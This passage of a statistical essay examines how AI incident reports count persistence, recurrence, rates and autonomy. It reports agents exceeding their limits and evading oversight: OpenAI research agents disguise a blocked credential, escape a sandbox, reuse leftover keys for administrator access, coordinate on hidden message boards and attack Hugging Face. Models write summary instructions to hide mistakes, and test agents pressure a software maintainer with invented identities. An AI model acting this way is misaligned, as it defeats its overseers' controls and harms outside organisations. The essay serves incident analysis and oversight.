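It also does not establish recurrence. A model that does something once may do it in every run or in one run out of ten thousand. OpenAI writes that the model "often kept trying" when it met restrictions, and gives a second example, in which the model disguised a credential after a security scanner had blocked it. "Often" is a claim about recurrence, but OpenAI gives no figure to support it, and the two examples involve different tasks and controls.

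OpenAI came closer to measuring recurrence when it tested its repairs. It replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with a new monitor that watches the whole trajectory and can pause it. OpenAI warns in a footnote that the model doesn't always repeat the misconduct in a replay, because of randomness and because OpenAI could not rebuild the situations exactly. The share of replays without the monitor in which the model misbehaved again would have been a rough rate of recurrence. Trajectory monitoring is a sensible remedy for sustained effort, since an hour of individually harmless steps can add up to an escape, but it would catch the behaviour without making it less frequent.

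### Footholds and carry-over on OpenAI's own systems

On July 19, a foothold and carry-over coincided. Agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI says the agents "did not need to maintain a persistent implant" (a hidden program that preserves access) because they could make new credentials at any time.

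The working key counts as persistence under MITRE's definition, which includes any access that lets an attacker stay, although a reader could conclude from the preceding text that there was no persistence. It was also carry-over, because one set of runs left the key behind and another used it.

OpenAI's clean-up had to deal with both footholds and carry-over. Its staff addressed footholds by removing 22 administrator accounts that models had created, on July 20, and later reinstalling compromised machines and rebuilding the affected cluster. They addressed carry-over by disabling 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. None of these steps would make the next agent less likely to try. OpenAI separately blocked ExploitGym from running and, on July 25, shut down the research model.

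Carry-over is easiest to establish when both sides left a record. On the morning of July 9, an agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a redaction) announced on the message board that it had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. The older agent sent it a file of findings, which the new agent used to direct hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues had both the messages and the transcripts, so they could follow the handover from both sides. Hugging Face had only its own logs and could not have distinguished this from a single intruder working without a break.

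A more difficult case appeared in September. When an agent's work outgrows its context, it writes a summary and continues from that. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes an unreleased model that put unrelated instructions into 27 such summaries, including some to disregard its normal constraints. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many instances of the model instructed their continuations to hide mistakes from the user. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that this happened in 2.15% of the summaries OpenAI monitored during that training, compared with 0.27% for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

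These instructions outlast a context but not necessarily a run. Under a strict definition they are not carry-over, because the same run continues. They can still do similar damage, because the model then acts on a plan whose origin is no longer in its context. The simplest solution is for disclosures to state which boundary the item crossed, such as the end of a context, the end of a run or a change of model.

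*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reaches a similar position by studying ordinary products. It says that what persists can include the state of a conversation, an unfinished task, a learned skill, the surrounding environment, and the authority to act, such as a credential that remains valid after the original interaction. It recommends reporting persistence "object by object". A saved conversation or a learned skill is neither sustained effort nor recurrence, so a product description and an incident report may use the same word to mean entirely different things.

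Lasting access can also be legitimate. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses "persistence" to mean whether an agent may stay in a user's environment after its task ends. The strictest of its three settings removes everything at that point, including the agent's access, scheduled jobs and connections to other services. The other two let the agent stay, but one bars it from starting new activity unasked and the other bars it from extending its presence beyond the original task. An agent with the user's permission to stay may have the same technical arrangement as an attacker with a foothold, so readers cannot tell from the word "persistent" alone whether anyone had allowed an account.

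### Recurrence after the board was gone

OpenAI unintentionally tested recurrence in July. On July 6 it replaced Artifactory with a fresh copy, which it says erased every message on the old board. On July 8 agents started a new board. About five hours later, PHASEONE10841, unaware of that one, started another, which became the main board. The agents had no old messages to copy, so the behaviour reappeared without carry-over.

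The runs were still linked through the model's training. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier board was available, and it found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. What the model learned then was stored in its weights, so clearing the storage removed the messages but not the tendency to write them. Preventing a recurrence therefore calls for a change in training. Researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create such boards since at least May.

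The size of the attack does not measure recurrence. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack quickly joined it. These agents read the same messages and took assignments from each other, so their decisions were not independent, and this does not mean that the model attacks outside companies in 90% of its runs. According to Mediafax, OpenAI said in September that messages between training runs can similarly undermine the assumption that each example in training or evaluation is independent of the others.

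OpenAI later built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. On its page introducing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond it 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0%. Figures like these are the right kind of evidence for recurrence because they give a frequency for a stated situation. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended it to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The failure rates that a 0% result can rule out also depend on the number of runs.

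### Wording that a reader can check

Developers have no common standard to follow here. OpenAI acknowledged in September that there is "no industry-wide framework with explicit standards" for disclosing misalignment, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In the meantime, the measures in the research papers suggest what could stand in place of "persistent":

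- the first refusal or block that the agent met, and the time or number of actions it spent on the same goal afterwards
- the limit on the run, and whether the agent stopped by choice, reached the limit or had somebody stop it
- the share of comparable runs in which the agent gave up
- anything that survived the end of the run, such as an account, a credential, a file or a message, and when somebody removed it
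- any later or parallel run that used what survived
- the number of separate runs that showed the behaviour, and whether they could communicate.

For the GitHub case, a sentence barely longer than one calling the model highly persistent could describe what it did: "After the sandbox blocked the upload, the model spent an hour looking for a way around the block, found one and posted its results; we have seen this in one run." The last clause is an assumption, since OpenAI has not published the count, but it would make clear that the claim is about one run.

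Some of these items are hard to supply. The log gives the time of a scanner's refusal, but reviewers have to judge when an agent should have known that its task was impossible, and two of them may choose times hours apart. For PHASEONE10841, the written reasoning shows when the agent concluded that its task was impossible. Without that reasoning, a reviewer would have to infer the time from the agent's actions.

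Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. OpenAI had Wijk and colleagues redact the agents' budgets, so outsiders can't tell whether three days of work used most of an agent's budget or a small part of it. The share *S* from *Knowing When to Stop* would avoid this problem, because a company can publish the fraction of the remaining budget that an agent used without publishing the budget itself.

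## Counting behaviour across attempts and sessions

The statement "The model attacked an outside project" is true whether this happened in one run out of a hundred thousand or in every run. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know what the writer counted (the unit) and the number of runs, users or hours in which the behaviour could have occurred (the denominator).

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes a July 2026 security test in which agents had to find their way through a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous security work. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such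 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

### What the numbers count

"How many times did this happen?" has several correct answers here.

| Unit | AISI's July test | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
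| Action | 19 | How much did the agents do? |
| Run | 10 of 122 | How often does an agent do this at all? |
| Model | 2 of 7 | How many of the tested models did it? |
| Evaluation | 1 | How many test set-ups need repair? |
| Incident | 1 | How many events should a catalogue list? |

Each run had one agent, so counting agents gives the same result as counting runs. Counting sessions can give a different result. If a programmer gives a coding agent five tasks in each session, and the agent oversteps its permissions in 1% of tasks, about 4.9% of sessions will contain at least one violation, and the developer could truthfully publish either figure.

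"Action" is the least standard of these units. AISI counted distinct things that an agent did outside the scope of the test, each of which could take many commands. Hugging Face's longer timeline of its own intrusion lists about 17,600 recovered actions, which are evidently much smaller steps. Because the units differ, the 900-fold difference between the counts doesn't measure the relative size of the two events.

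The count also depends on which actions the evaluator treats as out of bounds. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved, the task prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not include rules for using the internet. AISI counted actions that crossed the limits it had intended, which were stricter than those it had written down. An evaluator who counted only violations of explicit instructions might have found fewer than 19 in the same transcripts.

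AISI's post and technical report use different names for the units. The post uses "runs" and "actions", while the report, in the passage Willison quotes, uses "evaluation attempts" and "instances". The numbers match, so the units are the same, but a reader who saw only one document could not be sure of that.

### From a count to a rate

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. That is the rate in this sample, and another 122 runs under the same conditions would probably give a somewhat different one. A confidence interval shows how much the figure could vary by chance. The Wilson interval, a common choice for small counts, is

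(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p̂* is the observed share, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For AISI's result it runs from about 4.5% to 14%.

The average combines models with very different results. AISI reports 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves 44 for the other five models. Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so nine of the ten runs must have used Mythos 5.

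| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

AISI's headline rate of 8% depends on which models it tested and how many runs of each it included, so it isn't a property of any model. The rate might have been 21% if AISI had tested only Mythos 5, and it would have been 4.5% if AISI had added another hundred runs of a model that never showed the behaviour.

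Press coverage can make it unclear how many runs a count is out of. CyberScoop, a security news site, refers to "10 of 122 runs taken by two models", which reads as though two models had made all 122 runs. The two models made 78 of them, and 10 out of 78 is about 13%.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable unless it left the permitted area. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. Separate rates for runs with faulty and correct prompts would be more useful than the average, since a developer can fix a faulty prompt without changing the model.

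### At least once, every time and never

Suppose a behaviour has probability *p* in each run, and no run affects another. The chance that a run is free of it is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* runs are free of it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This gives two quite different formulas:

- at least one occurrence in *n* runs: 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>
- an occurrence in every one of *n* runs: *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

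At AISI's average rate of 8.2%, ten independent runs would have about a 57% chance of producing at least one case and roughly a one in 70 billion chance of producing a case in every run. "The model did this in testing" could describe either result, and a reader who assumes the second will greatly overestimate how often the behaviour occurs.

The same problem arises with larger units. In a one-line summary of a July study on its website, AISI reports "cheating behaviour in all of our cyber capability evaluations". An evaluation contains many runs. As a hypothetical example, if agents cheated in 5% of runs, an evaluation of 100 independent runs would have a 99.4% chance of containing at least one case. Cheating could therefore appear in every evaluation even if agents behaved properly in nearly every run.

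Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports an actual case of "every run", in a later AISI test where agents had to take over a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 out of 11, after an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The result shows capability, since the agents were supposed to attack the network. Leaving out the interrupted run is reasonable because the model didn't cause the interruption. If the agent had crashed the system itself, leaving the run out would have hidden a failure. Twelve successes don't establish that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would complete 12 runs in a row about one time in twenty.

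When testers observe no cases at all, a shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper limit. The question is how large *p* could be and still leave a 5% chance of seeing nothing. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The 44 clean runs of the other five models in AISI's test rule out, at 95% confidence, an average rate above about 7%. (The Wilson interval in the table is slightly wider because it allows for error on both sides.) Each of those models had only about nine runs, however. A model exactly as prone to this behaviour as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of getting through nine runs without a case, so the test gives little reason to call any one of the five safe.

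The rule also limits what can be concluded from OpenAI's 0% result for GPT-6 Astra in its test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target. If a model stays within its target in all of 100 runs, the true rate of going beyond it could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 runs without a single case.

The rule assumes that testers would have noticed a case. If their review catches only half of all cases, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Anthropic searched its own records by scanning transcripts for signs of internet access, then having Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents that the company already knew of and no others of similar or worse severity. A limit of one in three million, from dividing three by 9.2 million, would mean very little because Claude may have missed cases and the finding doesn't cover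 less severe ones. Most importantly, all four incidents happened in tests from one evaluation partner, where Claude was told it was in a simulation but had been connected to the internet by mistake. The relevant rate for that mistake is the share of runs in those faulty tests that were harmful, which could be thousands of times higher.

### A hundredfold reduction

OpenAI reports a more than hundredfold drop in the tendency to attack infrastructure for ChatGPT's production set-up. This figure is a ratio between two rates, so a reader also needs the rate before the reduction and the number of runs after it to estimate how many cases to expect.

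If the behaviour occurred in 5% of runs (a hypothetical baseline, not an OpenAI figure), a hundredfold reduction would bring the rate down to 0.05%, or one run in 2,000. Over 10,000 independent runs, the expected number of cases would fall from 500 to five, but the chance of at least one case would still be 1 − 0.9995<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 99%. A company operating at that scale should therefore still plan for the behaviour to occur.

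Other baselines, equally hypothetical, give very different results for the same hundredfold reduction:

| Baseline | Rate after reduction | Expected cases in 10,000 runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 50 | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 5 | 99% |
| 0.5% | 0.005% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.05% | 0.0005% | 0.05 | 5% |

The number of runs matters as much as the rate. A product with many customers may run its agents far more often than a laboratory does in testing. If the rate in production is one hundredth of the rate in testing but there are a hundred times as many runs, the expected number of cases is the same. Confirming a low rate also takes many runs. By the rule of three, it takes about 6,000 runs without a case to show that a rate is below 0.05%.

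The reduction applies only where the safeguards are in use. OpenAI states that the models in the July intrusion ran without its production system prompts, deployed security safeguards or automatic review of actions. The production rate is relevant to ChatGPT customers, but the rate without the reduction is relevant to a company that could be attacked by a model in OpenAI's next evaluation, unless OpenAI also changes how it runs those evaluations.

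### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in simulation

After its own incident, AISI built a test of whether other models would do something similar, and published the results on September 28, 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. In such an attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target uses. The targets in this test were outside the scope of the agent's task.

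These percentages come from simulated runs conducted before Astra's public release, with the security classifiers off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts. The 29.2% rate therefore applies to runs that start with such a summary, and runs without one could have a lower rate. Astra often asked for permission, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. AISI considers the main limitation to be that a model may notice signs of a simulation and behave differently.

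Help Net Security's headline describes the attacks as happening "despite being told not to". After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still completed attacks "occasionally", but the article gives no percentage for those runs. A reader who applies the 29.2% rate to the headline's claim may be using a rate from a different set of instructions.

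The article also doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't tell how precise the percentages are. Seven runs out of 24 and 70 out of 240 both give 29.2%, but the 95% Wilson interval would be about 15% to 49% for 24 runs and 24% to 35% for 240.

If the rates are accurate and the runs independent, Astra would have a 97% chance of completing at least one attack in ten runs, compared with 48% for Sol. A tester who ran each model ten times and reported only whether it had completed an attack could easily report the same result for both, although Astra's rate was more than four times as high. The chance of Astra completing an attack in all ten runs would be about one in 220,000.

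The July figure of 8% counts runs with any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts, while the September figure of 29.2% counts completed attacks. The two figures therefore don't show that the problem more than tripled. The July result would be zero out of 122 by the September standard, because the maintainer refused the malicious code.

A different test reverses the order of the two OpenAI models. Socket, a software security company, cites a simulation with 54,218 tasks in its post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Reviewers raised 34 flags of severity three or higher for Astra and 73 for Sol. If both models faced the same tasks, that is about 6 flags per 10,000 tasks for Astra and 13 for Sol. One task might raise more than one flag, so the share of tasks flagged may be lower. Astra still searched for credentials more often than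 Sol in the same simulation. Astra can be better behaved than Sol across a broad set of tasks and worse in a situation built to resemble a known incident. Anyone claiming that one model is safer than another therefore needs to specify the behaviour and the situation as well as the rate.

### When runs influence each other

The formulas above require independent runs, but the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were in constant contact. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Converting the 700 into a rate requires choosing a denominator. In the first row below, "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 90,000.

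| Denominator | Share that joined the attack | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | roughly 1% to 4% | What part of the whole experiment became an attack? |
| About 1,200 that used the board | about 58% | How many of the agents in contact with others took part at some point? |
| 533 active on the board just before the attack | over 90% | How readily did agents already working together follow the plan? |

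All three figures are correct, but none is the probability that a single agent working alone would attack an outside company. The experiments used several models. OpenAI launched agents in batches on different days, so some never had the chance to join the attack, while others arrived when it was already under way. An agent that found the board also found a plan, a set of tools and other agents asking for help, and without the board it might never have considered Hugging Face.

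The investigators found that the agents' actions were closely connected. In a random sample of 30 agent trajectories, nine had at some point received assignments that came from a single agent, PHASEONE[big], directly or through others. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 60 for each agent on the board. Agents with identical tasks formed teams, and there must have been many such agents, because ExploitGym has 898 tasks and 20,000 agents would average at least 22 per task. Even if those 22 had never communicated, they would not have been fully independent, because an impossible task blocks all of them in the same way.

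Statisticians deal with linked observations by estimating an effective sample size. For groups of equal size *m*, it is

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always behave the same way. Treat the 1,200 agents on the board as one group. With a correlation of only 0.05, which is an assumed value, they would provide about as much information as 20 independent agents. With a correlation of 1 they would count as one. Tens of thousands of runs with access to the same shared storage may therefore be closer to a single trial of "many agents that can reach each other" than to tens of thousands of trials of a model.

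Links between runs can also make incidents rarer but much larger, even if the average rate stays the same. At the hypothetical rate of 0.05%, 10,000 independent runs would almost certainly produce at least one case, and probably about five. If the runs were so closely linked that either all of them did it or none did, the chance of any case would fall to 0.05%, but a single occurrence would involve 10,000 agents. Communication can also raise the average rate, as it probably did in July, when agents passed on credentials and techniques that most of them would not have found alone.

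AISI's ten runs have a milder form of the same problem. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. Because of this carry-over, some of the ten runs might have been clean if an earlier one had been. The interval of 4.5% to 14% is therefore too narrow, though the published figures don't show by how much.

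*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows how much links between records can matter. It examined 336 records in which a generative AI system had acted and found realised harm in 81, or 24%. Treating the records as independent gives a Wilson interval of 20% to 29%. But many records come from the same few websites, and resampling whole websites to allow for this widens the interval to 15% to 38%. On those figures, the 336 records give an estimate about as precise as 50 independent ones would. The 24% is a share of published records, not a failure rate for agents, because nobody knows how many agent runs passed without a problem or with one that nobody reported.

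### One incident or several

AISI writes that its 19 cases "were not separate incidents", because they clustered into a few connected behaviours and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page also lists all 19 actions, by two companies' models, under one incident. Anthropic counts four incidents in its own tests, although the same partner built all the tests and the same kind of mistake exposed them to the internet. A table listing one incident for AISI and four for Anthropic would be accurate, but readers could learn almost nothing from it about which organisation had the larger problem.

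Kumar and colleagues publish rules for such decisions. They count registry records, each of which can represent an event, a campaign, a coordinated security advisory or a distinct vulnerability. They merge several reports of the same event and give each campaign one record, however many malicious files it involved. They record a vulnerability's disclosure and a later campaign that exploits it separately only if the campaign has its own source and raises its own question of realised harm. Before merging, they compared identifiers, sources, quotations, dates and titles, and a person checked every proposed match. Of 602 candidates, 115 were duplicates, which left 487 records.

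These rules work well to keep a widely reported event from being counted many times. But, as the researchers point out, they give each record the same weight, so an attack on one company and a campaign against thousands both count once. The rules also seem to treat similar harms differently depending on their cause. Malware that damages 50 companies is a campaign and gets one record, but if the same flaw causes a coding agent to delete files at 50 companies, with no attacker involved, each company's loss could count as a separate event.

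The OpenAI case is hard to divide into incidents under any rule. OpenAI's report treats the June and July compromise of Artifactory as an earlier event and says that the July intrusion used a separate vulnerability, so splitting by vulnerability gives at least two incidents. Splitting by affected party gives at least three, because the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems, Hugging Face and one other outside service. An editor who groups events by cause could reasonably list one, because all of them came from agents that had very difficult tasks and a shared package store. The agents' use of Hugging Face accounts on May 26 is the hardest event to justify including, because it took place in an unrelated research workload.

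Sidhu and colleagues list these questions as unsolved: when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model that is spread over many people or separate deployments. Even the start date of a well-documented case can vary. The AI Incident Database dates the AISI incident from July 26, while AISI dates the behaviour from July 25.

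The best way to count probably depends on what the count is for. An engineer who wants to know how many flaws to fix should merge events with a common cause. Someone estimating how often a model misbehaves needs the number of runs, including those without misbehaviour, and can ignore how an editor groups them. For compensation, the number of affected parties matters most. A catalogue can serve all these readers by keeping one record per event that lists the numbers of runs, actions and affected parties and notes which runs shared information.

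How incidents are counted can decide whether they meet a legal threshold. California's SB 53 applies its thresholds for catastrophic risk to a single incident. If the same flaw in a model caused $30 million of damage at each of 40 companies, the total of $1.2 billion would pass the law's $1 billion threshold only if the damage were counted as one incident.

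## What autonomy measures in an incident

When Hugging Face first described the July intrusion, it blamed "an autonomous AI agent system". The company's logs did not show who had given the intruder a task or whether anybody was approving its actions. OpenAI later said that its staff had set the task and that nobody had approved the attack. Whether that makes the agents autonomous depends on how one defines autonomy.

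In an incident, autonomy is the degree to which a system chose and carried out consequential actions without a person deciding or approving them. It combines the answers to four questions:

- Who set the goal?
- Who chose the steps towards it?
- Did a person have to approve consequential actions before the system took them?
- How long did the system run unattended?

Acting without approval, running unattended for a long time, choosing the steps and choosing the goal are separate aspects of autonomy. A program that backs up a company's files every night needs no approval and may run unattended for years, but it chooses neither its goal nor its steps. A coding agent may devise a whole plan itself and still ask permission before every command. In the July case, OpenAI set the goal of retrieving a flag, and the agents chose to attack Hugging Face along the way, acting without approval over several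 days. If the attack itself counts as the goal, then the agents set it, so a disclosure needs to specify which goal it means.

### Goals, steps, approval and time in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) separates planning decisions (what to do) from execution decisions (how to do it) in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A model read about 400,000 sessions, listed the meaningful decisions in each, classified them as planning or execution, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude's share is therefore about 30% or 80%, depending on which kind a writer counts.

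Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers approval and unattended time. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. New users let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so someone who has turned off approval may still be watching.

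The median turn, from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because a more capable model may finish the same work sooner. A model that works twice as fast would run unattended for half as long, even if users gave it just as much freedom.

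Readers can also confuse a model's running time with the length of task it can handle. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. That figure measures the tasks' difficulty, and the model may finish them much faster.

### The CSET levels and the registry's labels

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote a taxonomy of harm for the AI Incident Database. Its autonomy field, as set out in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, concerns how the technology operated "at the time of the incident" and has three levels:

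- Level 1: the system operates independently, with no simultaneous human oversight.
- Level 2: the system decides or acts, while a person actively observes it and can override it in real time.
- Level 3: the system suggests decisions or actions, and a person actively chooses whether to go ahead.

Level 1 is the most autonomous, the reverse of most scales. All three levels concern oversight. The nightly backup program and the agents that attacked Hugging Face would both be at Level 1, because nobody was supervising either in real time. CSET applied the taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, so it has not coded any incidents from 2025 or 2026.

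The Agent Incident Registry has four autonomy labels: assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. Kumar and colleagues use "approval-gated copilot" only for set-ups where a consequential action or tool connection must pass an explicit confirmation step. They explain the other three labels through boundary cases.

| Case | Label | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Assistant | The user had started the interaction, and the system had no ongoing task of its own |
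| Replit's deleted database | Semi-autonomous | The agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each, but within a task the user had delegated |
| Remoteli posting bot | Fully autonomous | The bot ran in a continuous loop, choosing and publishing text with no person checking it at the time |

In the EchoLeak demonstration of June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, leak data without the user clicking on the email. Nobody documented harm to a customer. The case is labelled "assistant", the lowest of the four labels, even though no person approved the release of the data. If the labels depended only on human approval, EchoLeak would rank as high as the Remoteli bot. The "assistant" label therefore does not mean that a system only makes suggestions for a person to check.

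In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database. The user had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. Although the agent disobeyed, it did not receive the highest autonomy label because it was still working on a coding task that a person had given it.

The Remoteli bot did much less than the Replit agent. It monitored incoming text and published text based on it, which takes no long-term planning. Its autonomy label means that no person was in the loop, and is only weak evidence of how sophisticated the bot was.

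Kumar and colleagues code autonomy by the "authority exercised in the event, not the product's advertised maximum". If a company advertises a fully autonomous agent but a customer makes it ask before every consequential action, an incident involving that agent counts as approval-gated. This keeps marketing claims out of the data. The rule also works well for the Replit case, where a freeze had withdrawn the agent's permission to make changes. A label based on the authority the agent had been given would have missed the changes it made anyway.

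The registry labels each event by the highest level of independent action shown in it. One unapproved command can therefore determine the label for a session in which a person approved a hundred others. Because the label describes the event, the same product may receive a different one in its next incident.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the best-known numerical estimate of autonomy in an incident. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that the AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the "tactical work" independently.

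The report also describes the decisions people made. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, then authorised the use of stolen credentials and made the final decisions about which data to take. Anthropic's shorter post under the same title puts the number of critical decision points at perhaps four to six per campaign.

The denominator of the percentage changes between passages. In the full report, the percentage is the AI's share of tactical work, while people account for 10% to 20% of "total effort". In the shorter post, the AI performed 80% to 90% "of the campaign". These figures agree only if tactical work was nearly all of the work. For example, if tactical work made up 70% of the total and the AI did 85% of it, the AI's share of the campaign would be about 60%.

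Anthropic based the estimate on the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not publish a calculation. The report includes two worked examples that list what Claude and the human operator each did. In one, Claude spends one to four hours looking for weaknesses and exploiting them, and the operator spends two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spends five to twenty minutes. The shares below come from counting the listed steps and comparing the times.

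| Measure | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Listed steps, exploitation example | 14 of 16, or 88% |
| Listed steps, database example | 9 of 11, or 82% |
| Working time in either example | about 95% to 97% |
| Final say at the approval points | none |

The working-time row pairs the operator's shorter times with Claude's shorter times, which is an assumption. Counting steps gives a result within Anthropic's range, but the result depends on how finely one divides the work, and Anthropic may not have counted this way. None of the rows includes the work of building the framework, the software that passed tasks to Claude and collected the results.

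In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described building the framework as the hardest part of the system and "human intensive". He also said that after Claude listed a target's assets, it did not test them until a person had reviewed the list. Klein called the case the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but "not fully automatic or fully agentic". His description is more careful than the post's, which claimed the attack was "executed without substantial human intervention".

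The request rate is good evidence of automation, but weaker evidence about who chose the steps. Anthropic first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. A person could not work even at the corrected rate, but a framework programmed by people could. Anthropic says Claude divided the attacks into smaller tasks and the framework managed the moves between phases. Without the logs, outsiders can't tell how much of the sequence came from each.

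The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that existing tools could already do what the report described, and that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such indicators privately with partners. That helps those partners defend themselves, but it doesn't let the public check the percentage. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that nobody outside knew how often humans had to intervene. Her objection applies most directly to the estimate, and Klein's answers only partly address it.

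Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports the views of academics. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90% figure and described "a hybrid model" in which the AI organised work under human direction. She noted that Claude had invented credentials, which people had to correct. Anthropic reports the same problem and considers it an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but does not say whether the human share of effort includes time spent checking. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks trivial but thought critics were overlooking what was new, that the AI largely ran the orchestration itself.

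The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. The estimate could be accurate even if he was right about the motive, and checking it would require the same unpublished records.

The existing codes would leave out most of this detail. Under CSET's definitions, the reconnaissance would probably be Level 1 and the decision to exploit a weakness Level 3. The registry uses the highest level shown, so "semi-autonomous" would fit best, since Claude worked for hours within a task that people had delegated. GTG-1002 would then have the same label as the Replit case, even though human operators approved the main decisions in GTG-1002 and the Replit user had forbidden any change.

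### Harm rates by autonomy label

Among the registry's 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, the share with realised harm rises with the autonomy label. It is 8% for both assistants and approval-gated copilots, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating this pattern as strong evidence that autonomy makes incidents more harmful.

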